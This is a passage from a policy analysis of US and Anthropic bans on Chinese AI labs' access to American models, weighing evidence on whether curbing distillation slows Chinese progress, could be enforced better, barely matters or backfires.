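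The effect of the bans is particularly hard to isolate in late 2026 because the new US rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, only months after Anthropic's crackdown and the advisory from the US security agencies. Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month lag attributes the pressure on Chinese labs to export controls and the distillation crackdown together. If the forecast comes true, it won't be clear how much of the lag each caused.

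### Research, open weights and published methods

Chinese labs have contributed their own research. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large open models that activate only the most relevant parts of the network for each token, a design now standard at the frontier. In December 2025 a DeepSeek model became the first open model to reach gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources, and played down the role of distillation.

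Epoch AI doubts that talent gives Chinese labs an edge over American ones. US labs can run many more experiments and can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Talent can explain how Chinese labs stay fairly close with much less computing power, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would catch up.

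Published research helps labs reproduce each other's advances. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. An access ban can't prevent this, because a lab can learn from a paper or a product announcement that an idea works.

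Chinese labs still have to do research, even though they can copy ideas. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. This is also evidence against the view that they mainly repackage answers from US models, although some of the experiments may be about how best to use those answers.

Chinese labs can distil one another's open-weight models, so any gains one lab makes from a US model can spread to the others. CNAS treats this as a reason to stop the first extraction from a US model. Lambert instead argues that open models may be easier to learn from anyway, because developers can inspect and modify them. A ban that stopped nine labs out of ten might reduce the transfer by much less than nine-tenths if the tenth kept publishing good models.

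### The pace of US releases

US labs can widen the gap with Chinese labs by improving faster. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gained 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index with the restricted Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it, while Moonshot gained 13.8. One unreleased or restricted model can therefore change the estimated trend more than any ban plausibly could.

Delayed US releases have the opposite effect and could have made K3 look closer to the frontier in points. In July, The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reported that US officials, worried about hackers, had held up the latest American models for several weeks. scaling01 also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty. These delays would not have shortened K3's 4.4-month lag, because the US model it had to match came out in March.

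A delayed release also postpones when a distiller can start collecting the model's answers. If Chinese progress depends heavily on US outputs, slower US releases should slow Chinese models too, as mtslive suggests. If it depends mostly on Chinese labs' own research, those labs should keep improving and catch up. A long pause in US releases would test which is true better than any access ban so far, but a few weeks is too short.

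### The main reason, or one factor

In a November 2026 Reuters report, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, according to AsiaOne. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The official knew about the July talks in Chengdu, where the US Commerce Department raised distillation with Chinese regulators. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, and made no concrete commitments. An American negotiator has a reason to stress distillation, just as people close to Chinese labs have a reason to stress engineering, and none of the three sources gave Reuters a measurement.

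Their statements could both be true. If distillation accounted for 40 per cent of the narrowing and four other factors for 15 per cent each, it would be the main reason and also one factor among several. Such percentages are hard to assign, though, because the causes interact. Distilled answers help a lab more when it is short of chips, and the lab needs good engineers to use them.

The official's claim is more plausible for 2026, when Anthropic traced very large volumes of exchanges to Chinese labs, than for earlier periods. The largest narrowing on record ended in January 2025, when R1 brought the gap down to 3 points.

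Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation offsets a tenfold shortage of computing by a factor of several gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If that factor is three, and the computing behind frontier models, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year, distillation makes up for 12 × log₁₀ 3, or 5.7, months of growth. If computing grows thirtyfold a year, it makes up for 3.9 months. Under these assumptions, a lab now five months behind would be nine to eleven months behind without distillation.

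That would support the official, but the calculation probably overstates the case. Some of Epoch AI's evidence comes from small models that learned from much stronger ones, and leading Chinese labs now start from a far better position. It also covers distillation from any model, including open Chinese ones that no access ban affects. If the official is right, the distillation that the bans were supposed to stop has been the main cause of China's progress while they were in force, which wouldn't show that the bans are working.

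### The case for stronger enforcement

People who want tighter bans argue that the current ones can be evaded but are worth improving. CNAS says it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable firms in a ruthless market to run such elaborate campaigns for nothing. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that it valued the newest model's answers.

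The behaviour shows that the labs expect some benefit, though not necessarily a large one. Answers from US models cost little compared with the millions a lab spends on training, so a lab would buy them even for a small improvement.

CNAS's better argument is that Chinese labs may depend on American models for expert solutions and practice problems, because China has no real equivalent of the US firms that sell them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by the technology writer Kevin Xu, supports the claim that China lacks comparable suppliers. Researchers at one Chinese lab told Xu's group that they had tried local data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the trouble.

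tilmanr and Schaeffer add that distillation deserves special attention because it may contribute a good deal and is relatively fixable. Interconnects disputes that it is fixable. It considers a complete block almost impossible while companies sell their best models through an API, and expects limits on chip sales to achieve far more. A company could keep its strongest model inside its own products, where it can watch users more closely, but it would lose the businesses that build on the API. Enforcement doesn't have to be complete to be useful, though. If labs had to pay ten times as much for each answer, they would presumably buy fewer.

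Just Security argues that the government should impose harsher penalties on labs that distill US models, because a lab that gets caught now loses little more than its accounts. One of its proposals would stop US cloud companies from renting training computers to those labs. This might well slow them down. But if the gap between US and Chinese models then widened, the lost computing power could explain all of the change, and the government might wrongly credit the fall in distillation.

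### The case that the bans barely matter

The policy implications of this argument depend on why the bans are thought to have little effect. If they are easy to evade, better bans might succeed, but if distillation adds little to Chinese labs' capabilities, even a perfect ban would achieve little.

There is strong evidence that labs can evade the bans cheaply. They have quickly replaced closed accounts, and resellers' prices for Claude tokens didn't rise noticeably after the July crackdown. It is still uncertain whether having to evade the bans has reduced the quality of the data labs collect. A lab that has to spread its questions over thousands of accounts may find it harder to collect long agentic sessions than one with an open contract.

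*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* makes the second argument. It describes US labs as distilling from human experts they pay, while Chinese labs distil from US models because that is much cheaper and nearly as good. On this view, losing access would mainly raise the Chinese labs' costs. Xu agrees that a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback, because a data industry needs little capital and no rare technology.

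Xu and CNAS both start from China's lack of a good data-vendor industry but reach opposite conclusions. They disagree mostly about how quickly China could build one. Losing access to US models would hardly matter if that took three months, but it could matter a great deal if it took two years, since China's present lag is only about five months.

Xu also predicted that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer more than labs inside large technology companies, because independent labs distil to make up for a lack of data, while the others can use their parent company's. Xu noted that Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the large companies. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public soon afterwards, and by September Alibaba had the highest count of any lab. Alibaba may still need the data less than Moonshot does, but having a rich parent company clearly didn't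 remove the incentive to distil.

The main weakness in both authors' case is that a temporary setback can still be worthwhile. US officials who fear a particular cyber capability might value a three-month delay, even if Chinese labs eventually reach the same level.

### The case that the bans backfire

Some critics argue that the bans strengthen the companies they are meant to hold back. The best evidence comes from July 2024. Lu reports that Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens to developers who left OpenAI, and that Baidu gave away its flagship model for the first time. Lu compares this with Google's departure from the Chinese search market in 2010, after which Baidu's share rose from under 60 per cent to over 70 per cent. More customers give a lab revenue and examples of real use, which help it build its next model.

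The offers show what Chinese companies hoped to gain but don't measure how much they gained. Lu found that many developers doubted Chinese models could replace GPT straight away. Even without a US ban, Beijing's rules would have kept foreign chatbots out of most of the public market.

In *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, a column in a Chinese state newspaper, Liang and Hu (2025) argue that Anthropic loses experience as well as revenue by leaving one of the largest AI markets. They predict that the ban will spur Chinese innovation, as they believe the chip controls did. Their evidence is thin, since it includes Reddit comments, and the chip comparison only partly supports their prediction, because Chinese chipmakers have improved under the controls but Chinese labs still can't get enough chips.

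Chinese models have also become popular in countries where no ban applies. Luong counts over 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index at a quarter of the price. Low prices and open weights explain this demand better than access bans do, although the bans may have helped the labs secure customers at home.

Some American companies now build on Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, a US lab, used data from Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by Sequoia, a venture capital firm. Sequoia complains that a Western lab may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model, while US companies' terms forbid it to learn from GPT or Claude. If Kimi learned from Claude, US labs that train on Kimi's data may be indirectly acquiring capabilities from a US model. *US and Chinese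 AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions.

This is a burden on US developers, but it comes from the clause on competing models, which applies equally in the US and China. If Anthropic dropped the ownership rule, Thinking Machines would still need permission to train on Claude.

The access bans do make it harder for Anthropic to see who is using its models, because they push ordinary Chinese users into resellers' accounts. But even with open access, a lab that planned to break the clause on competing models would have reason to hide behind other accounts, so lifting the bans would mostly reveal the customers Anthropic has least need to watch. That would help somewhat, because the labs would be easier to find with fewer ordinary users in the resellers' traffic.
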